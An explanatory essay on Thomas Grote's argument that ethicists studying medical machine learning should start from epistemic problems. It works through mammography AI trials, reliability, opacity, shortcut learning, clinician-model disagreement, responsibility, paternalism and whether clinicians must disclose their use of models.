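# Thomas Grote on putting epistemology before ethics in medical machine learning

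## Machine learning in the clinic and how Grote came to the thesis

Thomas Grote is a philosopher who works on machine learning, especially in medicine. His paper *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics*, published in the journal *Inquiry* in January 2024, is about where philosophers should begin when they study medical software that makes predictions. Epistemology is the study of knowledge, evidence and justified belief, such as what a doctor has good reason to think about a patient. Ethics is the study of how people ought to act and what they owe one another, such as whether the doctor may treat that patient without asking. Grote holds that many ethical problems of medical machine learning arise from epistemic ones, and that ethicists make more progress if they start with the epistemic problems.

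### A model for mammograms

A machine learning model is a program that learns from data how to predict something. In breast cancer screening, for example, a woman in her fifties with no symptoms comes in for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. A radiologist looks at the images and has to decide whether to clear her or recall her for further tests. A model has processed the same images, and the radiologist's screen shows its output, a 30 percent probability of cancer.

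The program learned the rule that produced the 30 from examples; nobody wrote it. Developers collected many old mammograms, with records of which women turned out to have cancer, and fed them to the program, which has millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each image the program computes a score. A formula called the loss measures how far that score is from the truth (1 for cancer, 0 for none), and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After enough rounds the scores come close to the records. In *Shaking up the dogma*, a draft that came after the *Inquiry* paper, Grote and Buchholz describe the model in general terms as finding a function *f* that predicts a variable *Y* from inputs *X* within a probability distribution *D*. Here *X* is the image, *Y* is cancer or its absence, and *D* covers the women, clinics and X-ray machines behind the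 data. Nothing guarantees in advance that *f* gives the right answer, and any assurance depends on further conditions, such as how closely *D* resembles the place where doctors will use the model.

A model could do well on its training images by memorising them, so developers hold some data back, run the finished model on it and compare the predictions with what happened. The two most important figures in screening are sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also means recalling more healthy women.

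Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran such a test on Google's mammography system, using the images of 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model's sensitivity was 54.1 percent, against 43.7 percent for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3 percent, against 95.2 percent. The sensitivities are low because the team followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that surfaced long after the mammogram. Of the cancers that screening found at the time, the model caught 91.3 percent.

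Those are good results, but most of the women the model flagged did not have cancer. Out of every 1,000 women, it flagged about 65, of whom about 9, or roughly one in seven, had cancer. The first human reader's recalls were right at about the same rate. Someone who hears "94 percent specific" and concludes that a flagged woman very probably has cancer is seriously mistaken, even though the figure is correct.

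The score also needs interpreting, because a radiologist cannot tell from the figure 30 alone what she ought to believe. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 30 in 100 of the women given a score of 30 percent have cancer. Kelly and colleagues found that their model was not perfectly calibrated as a measure of the probability of disease. Papers on commercial products interpret the scores in different ways. *Contrast-Enhanced Mammography and Deep Learning-Derived Malignancy Scoring in Breast Cancer* treats the score that iCAD's ProFound software gives a single lesion as an estimated probability of malignancy. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes the same software's score for a whole mammogram more vaguely, as a degree of confidence relative to the training database. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between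 AI and Human Readers*, which used a product from the Korean company Lunit, the researchers followed the vendor's advice and counted any score above 10 percent as suspicious.

### Reliability, opacity and advice

Reliability is how dependably a model gives correct outputs in the conditions where people use it. Test results from one setting are only indirect evidence of reliability. Grote, Genin and Sullivan begin *Reliability in Machine Learning* by observing that models often reach impressive accuracy in training and then fail in unexpected ways in the real world. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

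After the retrospective test, Kelly and colleagues connected Google's system to two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24, where it processed new mammograms without influencing anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from around 2016. At that threshold the system would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. They suspected several causes, including newer X-ray machines. There was already evidence for this cause in their older data, where the system recalled 10.9 percent of women on images from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3 percent on images from its predecessor.

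The model still told cancers from healthy tissue as well as it had before the move. The chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, a standard measure of this ability, was 0.98 both before and after. But the meaning of any given score had changed, and a radiologist who sees one patient at a time would have had a hard time noticing.

A model is opaque when people cannot tell how or why it reaches its outputs. A network with millions of parameters is usually opaque, even to the people who built it, though it may still be highly reliable. In the NHS trial, the national screening software required a reason for each recall, and the model could not provide one. It could mark the suspicious region of the image, but a human colleague could also have explained what looked suspicious about it.

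How much this matters depends on how the model is used. It can replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in Britain, it can sort the images so that some get one reader and others two, or its output can serve as advice to a radiologist who still makes the decision. Grote is concerned with the last use, which is called decision support.

Decision support of this kind is now being tested and used in clinics. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening in which software sorted the images and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Sensitivity, measured over a shorter follow-up than in the British study, was 80.5 percent with the software and 73.8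 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method.

### What bioethicists ask, and why a model is not quite a drug

Bioethicists usually ask four questions about a medical intervention. Does it benefit the patient? What harm might it do? Does it respect her autonomy, her right to make informed decisions about her own body? Is it just, meaning that its benefits and burdens fall fairly across different groups of people? These questions can be hard to answer for a blood pressure pill, but it is fairly clear what they are about, because the pill acts on the body whether or not the doctor understands the chemistry.

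The mammogram model can help or harm a patient only by changing what the radiologist believes. If the 30 percent figure is well founded and the radiologist dismisses it, the patient gains nothing. If it is an artefact of a new X-ray machine and the radiologist accepts it, the patient may have a biopsy she did not need. Judging how harmful the model is therefore requires some account of what its users will conclude from its output, and deciding who is at fault requires a view on what they *should* have concluded.

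The same difficulty affects patient autonomy. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, patients can share in a decision only if their doctors can, among other things, trust the source of the evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly. A radiologist who does not know what the score means cannot explain it to a patient. Even questions of justice can depend on unsettled facts. When Kelly and colleagues checked whether their model served women of mixed ethnicity as well as others, they had only 21 cancers in that group, far too few to tell.

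The philosopher Alex John London, whom *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes at length, has a good reply to all this. London points out that medicine is full of treatments whose workings nobody fully understands. Causal knowledge is patchy, "uncertainty is the rule rather than the exception", and careful testing of whether a treatment works is what protects patients. On this view, the model is much like a drug, and the Swedish trial is the right kind of evidence for it.

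London is surely right about the testing. A health ministry deciding whether to buy the software should look at the Swedish trial long before any philosophy. But the trial gives an average over a hundred thousand women for one arrangement of software and radiologists. A radiologist can't tell from that average whether to believe this particular 30 percent. Averages can also become outdated when a hospital buys a new scanner, a problem less familiar from pharmacy because a pill's chemistry stays the same.

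### From 2020 to the *Inquiry* paper

Grote wrote most of his work on these questions at the University of Tübingen, where he belonged to the Ethics and Philosophy Lab of the research cluster "Machine Learning: New Perspectives for Science". His Tübingen staff page lists his field as the philosophy of machine learning, with an emphasis on medicine. He has since joined the machine learning researcher Claire Vernade's group at the Technical University of Nuremberg. The publication list on his website starts in 2020 and mixes ethics with philosophy of science throughout, including papers on fairness, randomised trials, robustness and causal inference.

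Grote took the first step towards the thesis in a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, written with Philipp Berens, a machine learning researcher in Tübingen. They argued that models may make diagnosis more accurate but leave clinicians less certain what to rely on, and that this leads to ethical problems. They already put the epistemic problems first, but did not yet make that order a rule for how to do ethics.

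A year later, Grote came close to the thesis in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* (2021), a two-page reply to the philosopher Juan Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma. They had argued that doctors can be justified in relying on opaque systems if there is good evidence that the systems are reliable. Grote started from the division of labour in a clinic, where the system supplies a risk estimate or a diagnosis and the physician weighs it. This can lead to overtreatment, paternalism or defensive medicine, in which doctors choose whatever will best shield them from blame. Those are ethical issues, but in his view the central problem is epistemic, namely how physicians can know whether to trust the system's output. He cited studies in which physicians, especially novices, had no means of judging a system's trustworthiness, relied on it too heavily and followed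 its incorrect advice.

Grote thought developers and physicians could still assess an opaque model by using higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good a source is rather than about the patient. The British recall rates are evidence of this kind. A radiologist who learned that the model had begun to flag twice as many women as her colleagues did would have reason to discount its next flag, even without knowing how it works internally.

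The commentary's title also calls for a model that signals its own uncertainty. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) had made a similar case that January in *Second opinion needed*. They wanted models to give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, so that a model could abstain on a doubtful case and leave it to a person. For the woman at screening, the model would report that her images fall outside what it can handle, instead of giving the 30 percent. Practice seems to lag behind. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know."

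Durán and Jongsma had also warned doctors against deferring blindly to algorithms, because algorithmic decisions involve value choices. Grote noted this point in a footnote to *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know* and confined himself to the epistemic part of their paper. That is a normal way to limit the scope of a two-page reply, but proposing the same separation as a method for a whole field is a larger commitment.

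Two months after the commentary, Grote (2021) published an essay, *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies*, on the Tübingen cluster's website. He complained that the famous contests between doctors and algorithms had made the doctors work from images alone, without the records and conversations they normally use, and so revealed little about how well the two would work together. Doctors and models reason differently and make different mistakes. Models do badly on data unlike their training data, while doctors are poor at calculating risks. He wanted philosophers to work out what a doctor can and cannot infer from the explanations that engineers attach to a model, such as a heatmap of the regions that influenced its output.

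He spent the next few years working on separate parts of the problem. He and Berens wrote *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice* (2023) about the kinds of uncertainty clinicians face when judging algorithmic evidence. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) is about opacity. The thirty-page *Inquiry* paper followed in January 2024. It extends the diagnosis in the 2021 commentary, which dealt with physicians and trust, to patients, responsibility, paternalism and fairness, and adds a claim about how bioethicists ought to work.

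In *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics*, Grote argues that medical models are "cognitive interventions", which affect how physicians and patients reason and make it hard for them to know what to infer. He argues that many of the ethical problems bioethicists now study rest on this difficulty, and that the best way to make progress on them is to isolate the epistemic core of each and identify the epistemic norms that should govern it. These norms are standards for what people ought to believe, or how far they ought to rely on a source, given their evidence.

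## The argument for starting with epistemology

In the abstract of *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics*, Grote argues in four steps:

1. Medical models are cognitive interventions.
2. Because the models can be unreliable and opaque, and because models and people have different information, physicians and patients have trouble working out what to infer from the outputs.
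3. This trouble gives rise to many of the ethical problems that bioethicists now debate.
4. So ethicists do best to start from the epistemic core of each problem, with epistemic norms as guardrails.

An abstract is too short to defend such claims. Grote gives supporting detail for the first two in other work, mainly *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) and a chapter on public health written with Oliver Buchholz. The last two claims are more contentious.

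### Advice that acts on reasoning

The phrase "cognitive intervention" is easiest to understand beside the alternatives, which Grote and Buchholz compare in *Machine Learning in Public Health and the Prediction-Intervention Gap* using a study of heart attacks by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer (2022). The study used records of 250,000 emergency visits to a large hospital, and its model showed that physicians tested too many low-risk patients for heart attack and too few high-risk ones. The physicians seemed to be considering too few variables, since a model with 49 best predicted whom they would test, while the best model of the actual risk used 224.

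A health service could respond with a policy, such as rewarding doctors who order fewer tests, but that would cut the necessary tests along with the wasteful ones. It could try a nudge, which is a small change in how people see their options, or a boost, which gives people better information or a simple rule for deciding. Or it could show physicians the model's risk estimate. Nudges, boosts and risk estimates are all cognitive interventions, because they change how individual physicians decide. But Grote and Buchholz see an important difference. A physician who receives a nudge or a boost still makes the decision herself, while one who receives an estimate far better than her own can do little except defer, unless she knows something the model lacks, such as that the patient has a red face or complains of chest pain.

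This first step is close to a definition and is hard to dispute for decision support, but it limits the argument. If a screening programme let software clear mammograms that no radiologist saw, there would be no radiologist's reasoning to affect. The argument would then have to be about the reasoning of someone else, such as the officials who approved the software or the woman who gets her result by letter.

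Grote also argues that medical machine learning has a consequence for ethical theory, because ethicists are used to "individual agents, acting for reasons" and have to deal with a statistical model whose predictions come without reasons that a doctor could question.

### Why the output is hard to interpret

A model can be accurate for a bad reason. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The models had high diagnostic accuracy, but Grote recounts in *The Allure of Simplicity* that many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders instead of signs of disease.

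Researchers call this shortcut learning. It can happen when the images of sick and healthy people come from different places. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital with its own way of labelling X-rays, the label predicts the disease very well, and nothing in the training makes the model rely on the lungs instead. Testing the model on held-back images from the same collection won't expose the mistake, because the shortcut works on those too. The shortcut fails at hospitals where the labels look different.

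Developers could try to prevent this with larger and more varied data, or by removing the misleading features before training. Grote doubts that either would be enough alone. Medical datasets tend to be small, privacy rules restrict sharing, and an image usually has too many potentially misleading features for anyone to remove them all.

Even a model that takes no shortcuts is harder to interpret than its test results suggest. Take an invented model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent wherever doctors use it. In a screening programme where 1 percent of people have the disease, 1,000 people include 10 who are ill, and the model flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. So 9 of its 108 flags are right, or about 8 percent. In a specialist clinic where 20 percent of patients are ill, it flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, and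 about 69 percent of its flags are right. In general:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model is equally good in both places, but a doctor who moves from the clinic to the screening programme and keeps trusting its flags as much as before will usually be wrong. To interpret a flag correctly, she needs to know how common the disease is among the people she is testing, which the model doesn't provide.

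Opacity is the next problem, though Grote does not regard it as bad in itself. Most doctors, after all, could not explain how an ultrasound scanner works. He thinks opacity matters when it obstructs a purpose, and he names two that are central in medicine. The first is generalisability, meaning that a model keeps working outside its training conditions. Opacity makes this hard to check because it hides any shortcuts the model relies on. The second is good joint decisions by clinician and machine. If clinicians can't tell whether a prediction depends on medically sensible features, they don't know when to overrule it. This may partly explain the over-reliance among novices that Grote pointed out in 2021. In *The Allure of Simplicity* he adds that junior clinicians who defer to a model may find it harder to become experts.

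Physicians and models also work from different information. In the heart attack example, the model uses the whole electronic record. The physician takes in only part of it, but she can see the patient, hear his complaints and look at test results that the model never received. Grote and Buchholz write that the rules for overriding a prediction in this situation are "not well-understood". Philosophers have theories of disagreement, but these are mostly about people who share the same evidence. Under the best known, the Equal Weight View, two equally good judges who disagree should give each other's opinions the same weight as their own.

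Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack at 10 percent, and the physician learns that the patient's father died of one at 45. Raising the estimate would count the family history twice if the model already took it into account, but leaving the estimate alone would ignore the family history if the model did not. Because the model is opaque, the physician may not know whether the family history affected the score, even if she knows it was in the record.

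Patients are in a worse position than physicians, since most have no medical training to compare the output with. Grote is sceptical that developers should generate explanations for them. He thinks charts and statistical summaries are too demanding for patients, and would rather they learn how the model works in general from the clinician or a consent form. A patient's inference then depends heavily on her doctor's.

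### Three ways of dealing with opacity

The most common response to opacity is explainable AI, which means adding an explanation after the model has made its prediction. For medical images, this is often a heatmap, or saliency map. Grote thinks such maps are good at exposing crude shortcuts, such as reliance on a marker in the corner of an X-ray. But the maps only show a clinician where to look, not what to look for there. If a highlighted region looks normal to her, the model may have picked up an artefact or found a pattern that people have missed.

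The maps may also not describe the model at all. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random parameters and so had learned nothing. The maps often barely differed. Other researchers later replicated the result with medical models.

London, Durán and Jongsma are reliabilists, who prefer evidence of a model's reliability to explanations of its outputs. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of support: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote finds the list sensible but too vague to apply, because it leaves open how accurate or robust a model has to be. He also objects to their formal definition of reliability, on which a reliable model need only be more likely to be right than an unreliable one. A model slightly better than a very poor predecessor would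 then count as reliable.

Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design. He accepts that very simple models, such as decision trees, probably can't match deep neural networks on medical images, so he favours hybrids. His main example is a network for mammograms that Alina Barnett and colleagues built in 2021. It compares the edges of a lesion with typical cases that it learned from radiologists' annotations, and shows the radiologist the comparison. The radiologists scored 0.91 and the network about 0.84 on the usual measure of how well a reader separates malignant from benign lesions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

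This design is appealing because it comes closer to how radiologists reason. But Grote notes that researchers had yet to find out whether it reduces diagnostic errors when clinicians use it. This gap is important for the larger argument, which requires norms that work for a doctor seeing a patient.

### Trials of drugs and trials of models

London could reply that a good trial makes much of this unnecessary. Grote answers that drug trial results carry over to new places more easily than results for machine learning models. If a trial has included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often assume that the drug will have a similar effect elsewhere. A model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city, because that hospital labels its data differently, has different cameras or treats different patients. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a model for detecting diabetic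 eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, the model could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

The contrast is a matter of degree, since Grote concedes in a footnote that philosophers also dispute how far the results of drug trials generalize. His other complaint, that London ignores how clinicians interact with models, is weaker than it was in 2023. The Swedish mammography trial has provided direct and encouraging evidence about joint decisions. Radiologists in the trial worked with the software, and sensitivity rose without a loss of specificity.

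The average gain is less useful as a source of norms, because radiologists cannot learn from it when to ignore a mark, or how much of the gain came from sorting the images and how much from marking them. A clinic that buys only the marking function, or whose radiologists are less experienced, has to guess how much of the benefit it will get.

Trials and accuracy tests are harder still to design for foundation models, such as the language models behind chatbots, which developers train on very broad data and then use for many tasks. Grote, Freiesleben and Berens (2024) state their view in the title of their paper, *Foundation models in healthcare require rethinking reliability*. Grote and Buchholz explain part of the difficulty in *Shaking up the dogma*, where they write that even accuracy is "in shambles" for these models. When the training data is more or less the whole internet, researchers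 have trouble telling whether a model has generalised or memorised, and they can't easily determine under what conditions its predictions are accurate.

The mammogram model has one task and a right answer for each image. A doctor might ask a language model about a rash, a drug dose and a discharge letter, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. UCSF's *New Research Calls for Stronger Safety Tests in Biomedical AI* describes a proposal by Patrick Xian, Reza Abbasi-Asl and colleagues to tailor robustness tests to a specification of what the model has to do. This would restore some of the clarity of a single task, but each use would need a separate test.

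In 2024, Grote and Berens also addressed the ethics of medical language models in *A paradigm shift?* Such models strengthen the priority argument's claim that physicians and patients struggle to interpret outputs, but they make it less likely that anyone will soon find precise norms for doing so. A radiologist can discount a mammogram model's flags when its recall rate doubles, but a chatbot that answers questions about everything has no obvious equivalent warning sign.

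### What kind of priority

"Priority" can mean several things. Priority in time would mean that bioethicists should settle all the epistemic questions before they take up any ethical ones. Priority in explanation would mean that the ethical problems exist because of the epistemic ones. Priority in method would mean that the best way to solve the ethical problems is to begin with their epistemic side. Priority in weight would mean that knowledge matters more than health or autonomy, and should take precedence when they conflict.

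Grote's conclusion is about method, as the title of the *Inquiry* paper indicates. His reason for it is about explanation, namely that the inferential problems "lay the grounds for many ethical problems". Neither claim commits him to the view that epistemology matters more than ethics. That would be an odd view for a bioethicist, since the main reason for wanting a radiologist to have accurate beliefs is that a woman's health depends on them. Nor do the claims commit him to settling the epistemological questions before acting on the ethical ones. A hospital that has to decide this year whether to buy a model can't wait for philosophers to finish a theory of disagreement.

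The word "many" also matters. If a company sold patients' scans without their consent, it would wrong them no matter how well everyone understood the model. Grote can accept this because his claim about explanation covers only the problems that depend on what people infer.

Grote and Buchholz later described the *Inquiry* paper as part of a literature that argues for the priority of epistemology "at a micro-level", meaning problem by problem. They mostly agreed with philosophers who think moral and epistemic values are entangled in the larger picture. *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, a critical discussion of a common approach to medical machine learning, describes a more ambitious position that it calls the "informativeness account". On that account, epistemic evaluation serves ethics but is independent of ethical considerations. Grote's method seems to need a little of this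 independence, since isolating the epistemic core of a problem requires being able to work on it separately for a while. How much independence there is depends partly on whether moral values already affect the choice of epistemic standards.

### From the source of a problem to its treatment

Even if Grote is right that inferential problems lie behind many ethical ones, it doesn't follow that ethicists should start there. Frailty explains why many old people fall in hospital, but nurses put rails on the beds rather than wait for a cure. Similarly, someone could accept Grote's explanation of disputes about blame and still prefer a compensation fund that pays injured patients regardless of who was at fault. A hospital could also stop leaving hard cases to one doctor, for instance by having a second radiologist read every image on which the first and the software disagree.

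Grote has a reasonable answer to both suggestions. The fund would pay for unnecessary biopsies without preventing any. The second-reader rule is arguably already an epistemic norm, though the hospital adopts it on the doctor's behalf, and someone has to work out how much a disagreement reveals about the chance of error. According to Grote and Buchholz, the *Inquiry* paper calls for such norms, both for combining human and machine judgement and for resolving disagreements when the two sides have different information. Starting with the inferential problems also has a practical advantage if several ethical problems share one of them, because a single good norm could help with all of them.

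But the argument also needs the premise that the inferential problems are easier to treat than frailty. The evidence on this is mixed. Grote and Buchholz discuss an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which people worked with either a simple, transparent model or an opaque one. Those with the transparent model found its predictions easier to follow, but they did not make better decisions and failed to correct its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues (2024) found that people who used interpretable models became overconfident in them even when the output was obviously wrong.

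Grote and Buchholz warn against reading too much into such studies. The participants were typically students or people recruited online. They had little at stake and had never used the model before. Radiologists may well do better with practice. But they work under time pressure, and a norm is only useful if they can follow it in the time they have for each image. If they can't, the hospital would probably do more good by changing the staffing or the recall procedure than by giving radiologists a better account of what to believe.

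## Trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness as problems of knowledge

Grote tests his method on four issues: trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness. The abstract of *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* names them but doesn't include his analysis or proposed norms. The reference list includes David Christensen's work on disagreement and Brian Hedden's on statistical measures of fairness, which hints at his approach. Grote and Berens had already discussed all four issues in 2020, and other philosophers have since proposed norms for some of them. These papers allow a reconstruction of how the method could work, though Grote's own version may differ.

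### When to rely on an opaque model

In 2020 Grote and Berens imagined a dermatologist who is 80 percent confident that a patient has one skin disease, while a model reports a different disease with about the same confidence. They asked whether she should wake her superior, or whether the superior would be right to be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis. If a colleague disagreed with her, the two could compare reasons. The model gives her only a number, which may not mean the same as her own 80 percent, because neural networks are often overconfident and people's reported confidence can also differ considerably from the true probability. If both figures were well calibrated, she would have a clear rule for combining them, but as things stand she can only keep her diagnosis or switch.

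The ethical problem is that the patient may suffer if the doctor trusts the wrong party. The problem of knowledge behind it is whether the doctor has good grounds for thinking that the model is better placed to judge than she is. Grote and Berens borrowed a principle from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, which says that someone may take another's word if she recognises that the other is well placed to know, and better placed than she is, and has no evidence to the contrary. They doubted that a doctor could tell whether an opaque, overconfident model meets these conditions.

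Durán and Jongsma, who call their position computational reliabilism, think she often can. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they answered Grote and other critics by stressing that their list of reliability indicators was open to additions and that trust comes in degrees, depending on how good the indicators are. They accepted Grote's suggestion that a model should report its own uncertainty, and counted such reports as one more indicator, which can justify trust only in combination with others. This seems right, because an uncertainty estimate is also an output, and may be as misleading as the score after a hospital changes its scanner.

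*Justifiability and AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of action. Explaining a decision requires the reasons the decision-maker actually acted on. Current explanation methods do not provide these, but a decision can be justified by any good reasons in its favour. On this view, people can trust a justifiable model even if they cannot explain it.

A norm in the spirit of this exchange might be that a doctor should rely on an opaque model as far as the evidence supports its reliability for patients like hers, unless she knows something relevant that the model does not account for. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, show how hard such a norm would be to apply. In their invented case, a 75-year-old with a history of intestinal bleeding arrives short of breath, and a scan finds a small clot in a minor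 artery of the lung. Such clots can kill, but small ones may not need treatment, and the guidelines allow discretion. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without drugs, partly because the patient seems stable and fears bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs.

Pozzi and colleagues criticize three common rules for such disagreements. If Dr. Parker defers to the system, she discards what she learned from the patient. If she overrules it, she may lose the benefit of having it. Laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act, require that people be able to override such systems but give little guidance on when they should. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel recommend a second doctor's opinion whenever doctor and model disagree. But that takes time, and a clot may need prompt treatment. The second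 doctor might also propose a third treatment. The rule also assumes that agreement is safe, but doctor and model may both be wrong, in which case their agreement only makes the doctor more confident in her mistake.

Pozzi and colleagues class Grote and Berens among those who favour deference, which is a little unfair. Grote and Berens did write that "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", but they also held that the choice lacked proper epistemic support and described the philosophical debate about it as a stalemate.

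A more serious difficulty for Grote is that Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements. This would count heavily against him if his guardrails had to be protocols. But their own advice contains a norm, which is that the response should fit the source of the disagreement. They distinguish disagreements about what the evidence is, how much weight it deserves and which outcomes matter. Dr. Parker, for example, might weigh the system's recommendation with the rest of the evidence and settle on a shorter course of blood thinners. This advice is sensible, but a tired doctor at night would find it much harder to follow than a rule about when to call a colleague.

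Even if Dr. Parker knew the exact chances of a fatal clot and of a serious bleed under each treatment, that knowledge would not determine which danger to accept. She and the system would each be cautious about a different danger. The patient's fear of bleeding would then count as a reason in its own right, and no longer just as a clue to the medical facts.

### What a doctor must know to be answerable

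Uncertainty about whom to trust can also lead doctors to defer to a model to protect themselves from blame. Grote and Berens pointed out that a doctor who follows a generally accurate model can easily justify her decision if things go wrong, while one who overrides it and is mistaken seems to have ignored evidence. She may therefore defer even when her own judgement is better. A norm for when overriding is reasonable would remove some of that pressure, because she could defend her decision by what she knew at the time.

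The closest parallel to Grote's programme is the "ethics-through-epistemology" of Babushkina (2025), in *Ai, decisions, and the reasons to believe*. Her main example is a person with children at home who is deciding whether to adopt an animal that might be a dog or a wolf. The person can't see the animal, and has only the output of an image classifier that labels it as probably a dog. The person doesn't know that the classifier achieved its high success rate on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, or that it has learned to recognise the snow.

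Many philosophers of responsibility would start this story after somebody had been bitten, and ask whether the adopter, the developers or even the machine was to blame. Babushkina thinks this is too late. She separates responsibility *for* a decision, which concerns the outcome, from responsibility *in* a decision, which concerns how the person deliberates while harm is still avoidable. Being ready to accept blame is not enough, because someone could be ready to accept it and still do nothing to find out whether the animal is a wolf. A responsible person must evaluate the output as a reason for acting.

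She derives this obligation starting from the adopter's principle, which is to take the animal only if it is a dog. Deliberation can't change whether it is a dog, so all the adopter can do is make sure that the belief is well founded. The classifier is the only source for the belief, so the adopter has to ask whether its output is a good reason to believe that the animal is a dog. If it isn't, the adopter doesn't have enough information to choose, and should look for more or accept that the decision is a gamble.

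So far the argument fits medicine well, where models have made the same kind of mistake with labels on chest X-rays. But Babushkina also claims that a belief based on such an output is correct largely by luck, and that nobody should use AI in decisions without another way of checking the truth. A reliabilist would object that a classifier tested on wolves in forests and dogs in snow is no longer right by luck. She replies, in effect, that it is still not guaranteed to be right about a new case, but few things in medicine come with such a guarantee. Taken strictly, her rule would also remove most of a model's value where doctors have no independent check, such as in predicting which patients will become ill in five years.

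Durán and Jongsma set a more practical minimum. Physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable for the diagnostic procedure, and should understand the input data and its quality. They should also watch for decline in their own skills, but they don't need to become programmers. Like Babushkina, Durán and Jongsma think responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards.

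Even a doctor who met this standard might never discover the snow. The people who chose the photographs could have found it much more easily, so developers and hospitals need norms as well as doctors. Grote and Berens gave the example of IBM's Watson system for cancer treatment. Many of its recommendations were wrong, apparently because its developers had trained it mostly on a small number of made-up cases. When such a system contributes to harm, the company, the hospital that urged doctors to use it and the doctor who made the final decision may all have played a part, with none of them fully to blame. Grote and Berens suggested that shared or collective forms of responsibility might be needed, but were unsure how the law could accommodate them.

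Even if an inquiry established exactly what the developers, the hospital and the doctor each knew and what each should have checked, it would still have to decide how to divide the cost of compensating the patient. It would also have to decide whether a hospital that gave the doctor two minutes per case could fairly hold her to a standard of checking that takes ten minutes. These are questions about what people owe one another, though the inquiry could hardly answer them without those findings.

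### Advice that carries someone else's priorities

Watson also illustrates the worry about paternalism, or making decisions for people for their own good. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that the system ranked treatments by how long they would extend life, while some patients would rather have a shorter life with less suffering. If doctors simply pass on the ranking, its emphasis on longer life replaces the patients' own priorities.

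Grote and Berens thought this was basically correct and that opacity made the problem worse. A patient who cannot learn how certain the diagnosis is, or why the model recommends a treatment, may not be able to give informed consent. They saw the epistemic problem as determining which information from a model a patient needs to decide, and which the doctor may leave out. They warned that without standards for this, consent could become a legal formality.

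An obvious candidate is a norm that doctors must tell patients whenever they use a model. Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that they have no such obligation, at least for decision support with models that do not change after approval. He rejects the claim that staying silent is wrong, so he can still allow that telling patients may sometimes be wise.

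Hatherley argues that some of the risks supporters of disclosure often cite are exaggerated and that the rest call for a different remedy. If a model is too fragile to be safe, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it, and warning the patient does none of these things. The warning could even help the hospital, developer or doctor avoid blame, because the patient had been told.

Another argument is that patients would want to know, and that many would change their decisions if they knew. Hatherley replies that patients' preferences alone cannot settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but it would not follow that gay doctors have to tell them. He also uses the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's comparison with other influences on a doctor's judgement, such as half-remembered lectures,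 journal articles and her last thirty patients, which she does not have to list.

Hatherley notes that textbooks also contain hidden priorities. DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses with the aim of controlling blood sugar, which can raise the risk of dangerous lows that some patients would rather avoid. A textbook could give the same advice with the same priority built in. Disclosure also doesn't solve the problem of opacity, because revealing that a diagnosis came from a machine doesn't help a doctor explain it.

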